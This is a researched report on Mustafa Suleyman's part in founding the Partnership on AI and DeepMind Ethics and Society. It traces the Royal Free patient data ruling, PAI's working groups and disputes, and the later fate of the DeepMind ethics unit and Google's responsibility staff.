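# Mustafa Suleyman and the founding of the Partnership on AI and DeepMind Ethics and Society

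## Suleyman's case for companies governing their own AI, 2014 to 2018

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI. While at DeepMind he argued in public that the companies building AI had to take responsibility for its effects on society, and he helped set up organisations for that purpose. In September 2016 he co-founded the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft created to study AI's effects and recommend good practice. He also championed DeepMind Ethics and Society (DMES), a unit that DeepMind opened in October 2017 to research the social and ethical effects of AI.

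The Partnership on AI (PAI) and DeepMind Ethics and Society (DMES) are both examples of self-governance, in which companies set and police limits on their own conduct, alone or together, without being legally required to. Its forms differ mainly in how much power they have. Rival companies can share a forum, such as PAI, to discuss common problems and recommend good practice. A single company can set up a research unit, as DeepMind did with DMES, to study problems and publish its findings. A company can also give a board control over certain decisions, so that managers have to comply even when they disagree. Google agreed to a board of this kind when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

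### From activism to DeepMind

Suleyman came to technology from campaigning and public policy. At 19 he left Oxford University to help set up a telephone counselling service, which grew into one of the largest mental health support services of its kind in Britain, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*. In an interview with him, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours identified the service as the Muslim Youth Helpline. He then worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, the mayor of London, and helped start a small consultancy, Reos Partners.

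Suleyman founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a childhood friend, and Shane Legg, whom Hassabis had met at University College London. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to perform intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. The company favoured reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and receives a reward when it succeeds, according to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article for 1843 magazine that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources. DeepMind became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

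Suleyman was responsible for putting the research to use, first as chief product officer and later as head of applied AI. In his own biography, he describes the job as leading applied research and commercialisation. One project used DeepMind's algorithms to reduce the energy used to cool Google's data centres, by 40% according to the company. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated, since Google had long used algorithms for the same purpose. Another project was with the National Health Service (NHS), where Suleyman's mother had been a nurse.

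### Google's purchase and the secret board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600m, according to Hodson, or $650m, according to the Berggruen Institute. The founders did not want to give up control when they sold their shares. Suleyman later told a Bloomberg conference in Paris that DeepMind had been assured that nobody would use its technology for weapons or surveillance (Daily Herald, *Silicon Valley must consider tech ethics, DeepMind co-founder says*). The assurances covered only DeepMind's technology. By the time he spoke, Google had begun helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone imagery, and thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against the work.

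Google also agreed to create an ethics and safety board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, drafted by senior barristers in London. Under the contract, the board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it was built, and Google could not take over the intellectual property on its own. If the source was right, the contract legally constrained one of the world's richest companies, but it did so for DeepMind's benefit. A second source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. The board's power over future AGI also had no obvious bearing on a product DeepMind was already selling.

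The companies kept the board's membership secret, and outsiders could not tell what it had decided. Academics and reporters asked for names, but in December 2016 Suleyman still would not give them, even though he said he wanted to make them public, according to Nature World News (2016). DeepMind also depended on its parent company for money. In 2017 it billed other companies in the group £54m and lost £282m.

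### The Royal Free case

The project that made trust in DeepMind a public issue began in July 2015, when doctors at the Royal Free, a group of NHS hospitals in London, approached the company about building software with patient data. This led to Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, a condition linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) gives the most detailed critical account. Google and the hospital trust signed an eight-page agreement in September 2015, and the transfer of identifiable patient records began that November without notice to patients. DeepMind announced the work in February 2016 without saying how many records it held or of what kind. *New Scientist* revealed the extent of the data two months later.

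DeepMind and the Royal Free maintained that the records were used only to detect and treat kidney injury. Their agreement was much wider, allowing tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and had no clause barring the use of AI on the data. Within about a year of PAI's launch, the campaign group medConfidential (2017) sent it a letter disputing DeepMind's statements that the project involved no AI. The letter cited an official summary of research on predicting kidney injury with machine learning.

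The legal problem was consent. Under British rules, a hospital can share identifiable records without a patient's explicit consent if the recipient has a direct role in that patient's care. The Royal Free said that kidney injury affected more than one in six of its in-patients. Powles and Hodson reasoned that DeepMind might therefore have no direct role in the care of as many as five in six, though they admitted that the proportion was very unclear because the app also monitored people who never fell ill. Their stronger point was that the transfer covered more than five years of admissions and included people who had never had the relevant blood test and people who had since died.

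In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act by providing the details of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announcement faulted the hospital for not telling patients enough. The regulator asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* noted that the ICO imposed no fine. The ICO made no formal finding against DeepMind because the company was, in law, a "data processor" acting on the hospital's instructions.

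Suleyman responded anyway, in a post he and his colleague Dominic King published on the day of the ruling, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017). They welcomed the ICO's decision and conceded that DeepMind had thought of its work as technology for clinicians, when it should have been accountable to patients and the public as well. "We got that wrong," they wrote. The remedies they listed were a fuller contract, publication of later contracts, meetings with patients, and the Independent Review Panel, a group of nine outside experts to scrutinise DeepMind's health work. They added that the panel dated from long before any criticism by regulators or the press. That was a generous description, since according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), DeepMind announced the panel when it founded its health division in February 2016, three months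 after the data began to move and about two months before the *New Scientist* story.

When DeepMind opened DMES that October, SiliconANGLE linked the unit to the health data controversy in its headline, *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). DeepMind's own launch post, Legassick and Harding's *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017), did not mention the hospital.

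### The argument in his own texts

Suleyman made his case in short articles, blog posts and speeches, reusing passages from one to the next. He started from the view that good engineering alone does not determine whether AI does good. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), he wrote that the technology's benefits would depend on algorithms and data, but also on the "public engagement, transparency, and ethical discussion" around them. One reason he gave, at a London conference that December, was that designers carry their own biases into the systems they build, and will do so without noticing unless they think about it (reported by Brown in *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman*).

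In a January article for *Wired*, *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman* (2018), Suleyman described an emerging consensus that those who develop new technologies have a responsibility to help address inequality, injustice and bias. He wrote that they often fail because technology companies replace difficult value judgements with numbers they can track. It is easier, for example, to count "likes" than to learn what being liked does to someone's confidence. He had gone further two months earlier in the *Financial Times*, arguing in *Harnessing technology to challenge inequality* (2017) that a founder has to promise investors growth and then deliver it, which leaves little room to consider wider social costs or listen to critics. As a result, he wrote, the industry personalises soda drinks while half a billion people lack clean water.

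Builders who have narrow incentives, earn far more than their users and look little like them cannot work out the public good among themselves, so activists and the public have to take part. Suleyman called in *Wired* for "new mechanisms for decision-making" that would include the public directly, and conceded that this would be a radical change for a sector used to settling problems unilaterally. His example was PAI, which brought AI laboratories together with groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. He said its design let technologists and activists take part "on an equal footing". He had already told the London conference that independent members would hold as many seats on PAI's board as the companies.

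In the last step of his argument, Suleyman wrote that good intentions are not enough, because somebody has to do the "hard, practical and messy work" of finding out what ethical AI means. The Royal Free case is good evidence for this. By his and King's account, the team had listened closely to nurses and doctors and wanted to prevent deaths, but it still misjudged both the rules on patient data and how people would feel about a large technology company holding their records.

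### What he said about government

Suleyman did not present any of this as a substitute for law. In *Fair AI needs a fair society. How do we deliver?* (2017) he wrote that society as a whole would have to work out how to "use, govern and control" AI systems, and that government was one of the groups that needed to cooperate. The RSA (2017), a British society for social causes, advertised his lecture that November by asking whether any model of governance had succeeded in holding corporations to account. At the Bloomberg conference he proposed that governments create "sandboxes", contained settings for testing algorithms.

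Suleyman (2018) made his most definite proposals in a speech at the United Nations in January 2018. He asked for an expanded Universal Declaration of Human Rights that would include digital rights, for "representative oversight" of powerful systems, and for binding principles to ban unethical uses such as lethal autonomous weapons, which he called an urgent priority. In September he reworked the speech as an article for *The Economist*, *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress* (2018). The article kept the digital rights and the demand that institutions "guarantee ethical outcomes", but left out the oversight and the weapons ban. Editing for space could explain the omissions as easily as a change of mind.

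Suleyman favoured some binding rules, most clearly a ban on a class of weapons. But in these texts he proposed no regulator, licence or penalty for ordinary commercial uses of AI, such as hospital apps and ranking algorithms, and he did not say who would make companies comply.

### Advice or binding power

An advisory body would be enough for parts of Suleyman's argument. Researchers can find out how an algorithm treats patients without having a veto, and a forum can improve public debate just by publishing. There was a reasonable case for giving such a body only an advisory role. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quoted Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, as saying that an ethics board should only raise issues that software designers might overlook. Companies are also more likely to join a body that cannot overrule them, and in 2016 few people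 could have said with confidence what the rules should be.

Suleyman's premises, however, support stronger bodies than the two he is best known for backing. On his account of incentives, the pressure to grow leaves a founder little room to listen to critics. If that is right, better-informed critics will not change much unless they also have a way to hold the founder to account, such as a vote, a contract or a law. Giving activists half the seats on a body that recommends good practice puts them on an equal footing in writing the recommendations, but gives them no say over the products. Nor can an adviser "guarantee" an outcome.

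People involved in DeepMind's own oversight argued about this at the time. Mike Bracken resigned from the Independent Review Panel in December 2017 because he feared it was more window-dressing than oversight, several people told Hodson. Bracken had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and by their account Suleyman scoffed; DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it as the more radical design, since its members owed the company no confidentiality and could speak openly. Huppert had a point, because the public could learn nothing from the ethics and safety board, even though it had legal force if Hodson's source was right. But the panel could only criticise, and it had no power over Google.

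In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and Powles and Hodson had warned well before the takeover that this promise had little or no legal basis in the agreements with the Royal Free. Citing its contracts with the hospitals, DeepMind replied to Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for its other products.

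## The Partnership on AI: design, output and influence

PAI began with conversations among researchers at rival companies. Eric Horvitz, who directed a Microsoft research laboratory, recalled these "early discussions among colleagues" in a statement for the partnership. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, he said one reason for them was that companies were competing hard to build slightly better algorithms, while research into the social effects had not kept pace.

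The five companies announced PAI on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Conn's *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016) lists Suleyman and Horvitz as its co-chairs. The press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), promised openly licensed research and recommendations on best practice, and said PAI did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". The companies pledged an undisclosed sum over several years, though Horvitz told Xconomy that the non-profit would be "fiercely independent".

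The founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and five for people from universities and non-profits. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that DeepMind would fill Google's seat. To Parloff, PAI seemed partly intended to defuse public fears about AI. Apple joined in January 2017, before the board first met, and the board grew to twelve seats. According to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017), the outside directors included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts and Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser. This mix made PAI a multistakeholder body, in which companies, campaign groups, academics and others take part.

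Suleyman's documented work as co-chair dates mostly from PAI's first year. He announced the organisation for DeepMind and represented the company in PAI's leadership. In the letter *Partnership on AI*, Horvitz and Suleyman promised prospective members "a place for open critique and reflection" whose activities the partners would determine. In October 2017 PAI hired its first executive director, Terah Lyons, a former White House technology adviser.

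It is unclear exactly when Suleyman gave up the role, but he had probably done so by December 2020, when Horvitz and Lyons announced that Lyons was leaving and Horvitz signed alone as "Board Chair". Thore Graepel, another DeepMind researcher, was on the board by about 2021. The change may have been routine. Company directors served limited terms, and Apple and Facebook had already replaced theirs by November 2018, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*.

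### From members to recommendations

PAI did most of its early work through working groups. Lyons (2018) explained the system to a committee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*. Member organisations chose which groups to join, and each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. The first three groups covered jobs and the economy, fairness and transparency, and "safety-critical" uses such as healthcare and transport. At the time, PAI had more than 50 member organisations, which had sent more than 120 people to the groups.

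PAI's staff selected projects, managed them and sometimes paid for research. Staff and members then drafted a report or a set of recommendations, which PAI published. Members could contribute but "never individually dictate" the result, Lyons told Congress. The board approved the overall research plan but did not decide what individual projects concluded, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. PAI said this was meant to stop directors from controlling findings, including those that hurt the founding companies' profits.

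These rules partly protected the research, but they also limited what the non-profit directors could do with their half of the board. They could help choose PAI's subjects and approve new members, but they could not decide what its reports recommended. Company directors had the same say over the research plan, so they could influence which subjects PAI studied even if they left the findings alone. There is no public evidence that they used this influence to block a project.

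The process ended with publication. Companies needed the board's approval to join and then had to make an annual contribution. Members accepted eight "tenets" of shared beliefs and broad aims. Their most demanding commitment was to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Neither Lyons's testimony nor PAI's governance page mentioned any duty to follow a recommendation, any inspection or any penalty. On this evidence, PAI could not require a member to change a product or stop selling it.

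PAI also needed its members' money. It classed the main corporate payments as general donations, which companies could not reserve for particular projects. This made it harder for companies to buy a finding, but they could still stop giving. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reported spending of $8.0m in 2023 against revenue of $6.5m. In 2024 revenue recovered to $9.0m and spending was $8.4m. Companies provided 53% of revenue and philanthropy the rest, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Annual Report 2025* (2026).

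### The dispute over pretrial detention

In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which would replace cash bail with a system that relied on risk assessment tools. These are statistical models that use facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal history, to predict whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. The models are trained on records of other people and produce a score, which officials convert into a category such as "low" or "high" risk. Where to set the cutoff between categories is a policy decision, because it affects how many people stay in jail before trial.

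The Judicial Council of California (2018), which makes rules for the state's courts, asked for comments on how courts should use the scores. That November, PAI's staff invited academic members to contribute to a joint statement, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Seven months earlier, Lyons had told Congress that PAI was "not a lobbying organization". Commenting on court rules may well fall outside the legal definition of lobbying, but PAI was plainly trying to influence how a law worked.

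Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a PAI member, described the dispute from the inside in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). PAI's draft listed "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", including valid data, checks for statistical bias, training for users and evaluation after launch. Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the premise, because their own research had led them to oppose the tools altogether and they did not think technical adjustments could make the tools fair.

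They argued first that a risk assessment tool is trained on records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. If police arrest more people in one neighbourhood, the tool may rate its residents as riskier, and courts may then detain more of them. Better sampling cannot fix this if the records are a poor measure of people's behaviour. One colleague wrote that the draft seemed to "validate" the tools by treating the problem as a technical one. Another complained that the ACLU and MIT gave PAI legitimacy although no non-profit had "any power in PAI".

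PAI's staff did change the text to note that many experts believed a score alone could never justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and argued that the companies gave up little by it, because none of the major firms in PAI sold pretrial tools. The researchers urged the Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave PAI. Ito complained privately to a hedge fund executive that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say", but kept the lab in. The lab was still listed as a partner in PAI's 2025 annual report.

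Ito also used the word "whitewashing" for what such efforts had become, including at a 2019 meeting with Suleyman. Critics now usually call this ethics washing, which means using ethics bodies or principles to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Ochigame's emails are good evidence that some members thought PAI was giving cover to a harmful technology, but weaker evidence about the staff's motives, and Ochigame was a committed opponent of the tools who had volunteered for a prison abolition group. The case also cannot show whether PAI's founders continued a harmful practice, because by Ochigame's own account they did not sell these products.

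Other members made the stronger argument outside PAI. AI Now Institute's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), a joint submission with the technology justice group Upturn and several civil rights organisations, went directly to the Judicial Council. PAI's members could campaign separately, but the public had to look outside PAI to find out how far they disagreed with it.

### PAI's later reports on criminal justice

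PAI's full report on the subject was tougher than Ochigame's account of the statement suggests. The *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published on 26 April 2019, set ten requirements and concluded that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all of them. For example, governments should refuse tools whose makers claim that the workings are a trade secret, and defendants should be able to see and challenge the information behind their scores. As a general principle, the report opposed using the tools alone to detain people, but it was more open to using them to release people automatically.

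The report also took up part of the Media Lab's objection. Policymakers often ask whether a tool is fairer than the judges it would assist, but PAI's contributors generally preferred to ask whether it was better than other possible reforms. This left open the possibility that a court should not buy a tool at all. One option in the report was for courts to stop using the tools in detention decisions until developers had fixed the problems. But members could not agree on whether a better tool could ever justify detention without a hearing, and the report still described its requirements as a "minimum standard" for tools that governments might keep using.

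Between 30 and 40 member organisations contributed suggestions or text, but the report stated that it did not represent the views of any of them. This let PAI publish without unanimous agreement, but it also meant that no company had committed itself to anything in the report. California provided little test of the report's influence, because a ballot measure funded by the bail bond industry put S.B. 10 on hold.

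A year later PAI outright opposed one use of a specific tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, US Attorney General William Barr told federal prisons to consider moving some inmates to home confinement, partly on the basis of their PATTERN scores. Inmates who scored above "minimum" risk would not get priority. An earlier version of PATTERN had put 30% of white men in the minimum category but only 7% of Black men, according to PAI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

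*Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* (Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova, 2020) set out PAI's case that April. The paper argued that PATTERN counted arrests for minor offences as if they were threats to public safety. Its developers had not tested it on people sent home early, or under the conditions of a pandemic. It also took no account of illness, so a young man with diabetes and a record of petty offences could lose priority even though the virus put him in particular danger. The paper allowed that PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose of guiding rehabilitation programmes in prison.

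The paper was clear and timely, but the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* had made similar points earlier that month. PAI's later account reported no change in government policy. In May 2022 the Justice Department was still using PATTERN and reviewing its racial bias, according to The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022). As with S.B. 10, PAI was criticising a public authority rather than one of its own members.

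### Access Now's resignation

Facial recognition was a harder test because Amazon and Microsoft both sold it. In 2020 PAI published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. That October Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned after about a year as a member.

Access Now had joined believing that ethical principles could only be "a first step" and needed binding safeguards to back them. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had not found that PAI changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and recognised that PAI would not support one.

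The complaint about the ban came partly from PAI's design. An organisation that seeks agreement between the sellers of a technology and people who want to prohibit it will struggle to recommend prohibition, as Access Now could have foreseen when it joined. The complaint about company behaviour was more damaging, because influencing companies was a major reason for campaigners to take part.

Lyons replied in VentureBeat (2020) that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to build software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. She also said that PAI's work on fairness had influenced companies internally, but declined to name the companies.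 On facial recognition, she said that PAI decided case by case where it could have most effect and was not always best placed to take a stance.

Confidentiality may help companies discuss their failures frankly with critics, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Lyons's main claim. Access Now, which had been inside the organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. VentureBeat noted that PAI had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, a subject in which its founders had an obvious stake. PAI did have a project on sharing the economic gains from AI more widely. Meanwhile, the ACLU and Amnesty International, both members, campaigned outside PAI for bans on facial recognition.

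### Citations, adoption and changed conduct

PAI has since published more evidence of its influence, much of it in its anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*. For example, the White House cited ABOUT ML, PAI's project on documenting machine learning systems, in its 2022 AI Bill of Rights. Meta cited PAI's advice on publishing research when it released a language model, OPT-175B, that year. PAI's work was evidently reaching policymakers and developers, but the citations don't show that they followed it.

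PAI launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, and could build it without a company having to accept a recommendation. The database has collected more than 1,000 reports of AI failures, so a developer can look up what went wrong with similar systems before releasing a new one. The number of reports does not show whether the database has changed conduct. To show that, PAI would need examples of developers who had altered or abandoned a system after consulting it.

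In 2022, DeepMind went beyond citing PAI's work and adopted its recommendations on data enrichment, which means labelling, cleaning and checking the data that AI systems learn from. Companies often pay outside workers to do this. DeepMind's decision is the clearest example in the timeline of a founding company accepting PAI's advice about its own operations. However, the timeline does not describe workers' pay or conditions before and after, so it does not establish how much DeepMind changed.

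Of PAI's work, its framework for synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered) has the best-documented adoption. PAI launched the framework in 2023 with ten supporters. The following year, PAI published reports from 16 organisations, including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, on how they had applied it. Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa, supplied the final round of case studies in 2025.

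These reports are better evidence than a signature, because others can check what a company says publicly about its practice. But the organisations were describing their own practices, and had volunteered to take part. Even if a report accurately describes a new practice, the framework may not have caused it, since companies had other reasons to label AI-generated media.

PAI may also have influenced members by bringing them together. According to PAI's own timeline, conversations at a 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops technical standards for recording where a piece of media came from. If so, PAI helped to produce a tool that members could build into their products, even though it had no power over them. Lyons had asked critics to wait for this sort of slow, indirect effect.

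### PAI at ten

PAI is now larger and more involved in public policy than the organization its founders announced in 2016. It held its first policy forum in 2023 and contributed in 2025 to the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the law. This work is more likely to lead to binding rules than PAI's own recommendations are, but the power to enforce those rules belongs to the EU.

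Apple's Jerremy Holland succeeded Horvitz as PAI's chair in October 2023, and in March 2026 PAI announced new board leaders from the BBC's research department, the bank Capital One and the non-profit sector. By July 2026 it had more than 150 partners. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 focuses on trust across the chain of organisations that build, supply and use AI, especially as it relates to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity.

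In July 2026, for its tenth anniversary, PAI also promised to examine whether commitments to responsible AI are being kept. It announced the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record their actions and results, and an annual report on whether those actions are working. Chief executive Rebecca Finlay said of the responsible AI field, "What it lacks is proof." Access Now had made much the same complaint about PAI six years earlier.

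A working group with members from inside and outside PAI's community will guide the report's methods. The report's value will depend heavily on what the assessors can see. PAI has invited organisations to contribute to the hub but has announced no power to demand records or inspect a company, so a business with poor results could withhold them or decline to take part. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027.

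## DeepMind Ethics and Society: design, output and fate

DeepMind opened DMES on 3 October 2017, a year after PAI launched. In a Wired UK interview, *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (2017), Suleyman explained why the company wanted both. He said one of PAI's challenges was to persuade "all the companies and researchers to get on board". With its own unit, DeepMind could "start to do the work ourselves that I don't see happening elsewhere".

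### Suleyman's part

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led DMES and signed its launch post, which does not mention Suleyman. Harding had been a government adviser and a policy manager at Google, and Legassick was a technology consultant. Suleyman acted as the unit's public sponsor. He promised "a very meaningful team" and money for independent research, and he said the idea came from his seven or eight years as an activist before DeepMind.

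Suleyman may also have been responsible for the unit inside the company. In August 2019 its page was in the "applied" part of DeepMind's website, according to an archive link in Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022). Suleyman had been head of applied AI, but a website's layout is weak evidence of who reported to whom. There is no public evidence that he wrote the unit's principles, chose its staff or directed its research.

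DeepMind had been preparing DMES for 18 months, so the work began in about April 2016. That was before the five companies announced PAI and more than a year before the Information Commissioner ruled on the Royal Free case, so the ruling cannot have prompted the work. *New Scientist* also revealed in April 2016 how much patient data DeepMind held, but the work could have begun before or after that report.

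### Staff, fellows and principles

DMES started with about eight full-time staff, and DeepMind planned to have around 25 within a year. Six unpaid fellows from outside the company advised them. DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the company's year, names five: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the climate specialist Christiana Figueres and the researcher James Manyika. According to Gizmodo, the sixth was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. Coyle described the job as reviewing research, joining workshops and giving feedback.

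The unit had two aims: to show the people who build AI how to apply ethics in their work, and to help society foresee and shape the technology's effects. Its research had six themes:

- privacy, transparency and fairness
- economic impacts
- governance and accountability
- managing the risks of AI
- AI morality and values
- using AI to address the world's problems

Harding and Legassick also published five principles developed with the fellows, other academics and civil society. Under these principles, research should benefit society, rest on rigorous evidence, be open, draw on many disciplines and viewpoints, and involve the public. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) noted that openness extended to funding. DeepMind would always disclose that it had funded a piece of research, but it might keep the amount secret, so readers could not always tell how much a university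 department depended on the company.

### Authority over DeepMind's projects

DMES was separate from the secret ethics and safety board. Suleyman told Wired UK that the board, which he called "reasonably successful", dealt with AGI and looked 10, 20 or 30 years ahead. DMES was to study systems already in use as well as future ones, and to publish all its research in full. Its fellows had not signed confidentiality agreements, and Coyle said, "I can say what I like about anything, anywhere."

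The unit was more open than the board but, if Hodson's source was right about the board's contract, had much less formal power. DeepMind published nothing that gave DMES a right to approve, delay or stop a project. Neither body was therefore well placed to oversee an ordinary commercial product, since the board's subject was decades away and DMES could only advise. The Independent Review Panel provided some of this oversight, but only for health.

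It was unclear whether DMES would study DeepMind's own work. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* found "no indication" that it would. Suleyman, however, had said he wanted anthropologists, sociologists and specialists in bias and autonomous weapons to work alongside the research and software teams and give them feedback, which he thought a team could not get from reading an outside paper. This would have let DMES influence products early, when changes are easier to make, but the teams could still have ignored its advice. Gizmodo pointed out that DMES might advise against a use of AI that Google expected to be profitable, and DeepMind did not explain what would happen in that case.

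### Lectures, grants and a citizens' jury

Most of the work that can be traced to DMES is public events and projects that other organisations carried out. The day after the unit opened, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced a 2018 lecture series with DeepMind on AI research and its consequences. That autumn DeepMind also worked with partners on a session at a Wired festival in London. Joy Buolamwini, who leads the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, joined a discussion of bias, and experts from Human Rights Watch, the disarmament group Article 36 and the British armed forces joined one on autonomous weapons.

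The best-documented project is the Forum for Ethical AI, which the RSA ran with support from DMES. The forum's first report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Balaram, Greenham and Leonard), presented a YouGov survey about automated decision systems, computer systems that make decisions about people or help officials make them. Only 32% of respondents knew that anyone used AI for decisions, and 9% knew of automated decisions in criminal justice. About 60% opposed the use of these systems in criminal justice and the workplace.

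The RSA then held a citizens' jury, in which a small group chosen to reflect the wider population hears from experts, debates and gives a verdict. DeepMind paid for it, and an advisory board helped the RSA keep the findings independent. Between 25 and 29 people met over four days in 2018 to decide when, if ever, automated decision systems are appropriate. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* reported the results in October 2019. The jurors trusted the NHS and broadly supported its use of AI, but worried that data collected to train a system might be used for something else, such as insurance claims. They were more suspicious of police use of facial recognition. They wanted independent outside audits, a person involved in important decisions, and accountability through measures such as a legal right to an explanation and an appeal.

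This was useful research, and DeepMind deserves some credit for funding it. The jurors had asked for stronger checks than DMES could place on DeepMind, and their worry about the reuse of health data applied to the company's recent history. In the foreword, the RSA's chief executive, Matthew Taylor, called for large technology companies to build public deliberation into their own governance. There is no public evidence that DeepMind did so or changed a product because of the jury.

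DMES also funded academics. According to DeepMind's undated web page *Safety and Ethics*, the company gave unrestricted grants to several universities. The page does not name the universities or list any papers by the unit. DeepMind researchers published on AI ethics in these years, but an author's link to the company does not show that a paper came from DMES. This makes it hard to judge the unit by the standard Bostrom proposed at its launch, which was to pay more attention over time to "those that actually produce useful research".

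### How the unit disappeared from view

DeepMind does not appear to have announced an end to DMES. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the project as "put to rest" but gives no closing date. It is also unclear whether the unit ever reached 25 staff or when Harding and Legassick stopped leading it.

Two undated DeepMind job advertisements suggest that Ethics and Society's work became part of the company's internal processes. *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society* describes a job on the "Ethics & Society team" assessing the risks and benefits of life sciences projects and making recommendations to the researchers. *Ethics Research Scientist* uses the name "Ethics Research Team" and describes a job combining peer-reviewed research with ethics training, support for review processes and case studies "primarily for internal use". The second team may have replaced the first, or the two may have coexisted.

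By September 2022 DeepMind was explaining its ethical decisions through a set of company-wide Operating Principles. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) uses them to describe how the company released AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If people who had worked in DMES helped to develop these principles, the unit may have had more influence after its name fell out of use than before, though outsiders would have found that influence harder to see.

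### Google's transfer of responsibility staff in 2026

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move DeepMind's "AI responsibility" team into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave the team's size as roughly 90 people and the date of the move as early September. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on people, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of the Journal's report.

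Some staff feared losing their independence and their access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Without that access, they might not know which risks to look for. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that many teams across Google work on safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform its models and products.

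Google's argument is plausible, because an ethics team can review developers' work without sitting beside them. Google's Responsible Innovation team had checked projects against the company's AI principles from inside the same global affairs division. But by January 2024 that team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, as Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

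Neither account of the 2026 transfer connects the 90 staff with DMES. Google had also moved other staff into DeepMind in the meantime, including the Responsible AI teams from its research division, as it announced in *Building for our AI future* in 2024. Some people or methods from DMES may have survived in the team, but there is no good evidence that the team descended from DMES. The transfer does show how little control such staff have over their position, since Google could move them to the division responsible for lobbying even though some of them did not want to move.

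### Was DMES a working ethics office?

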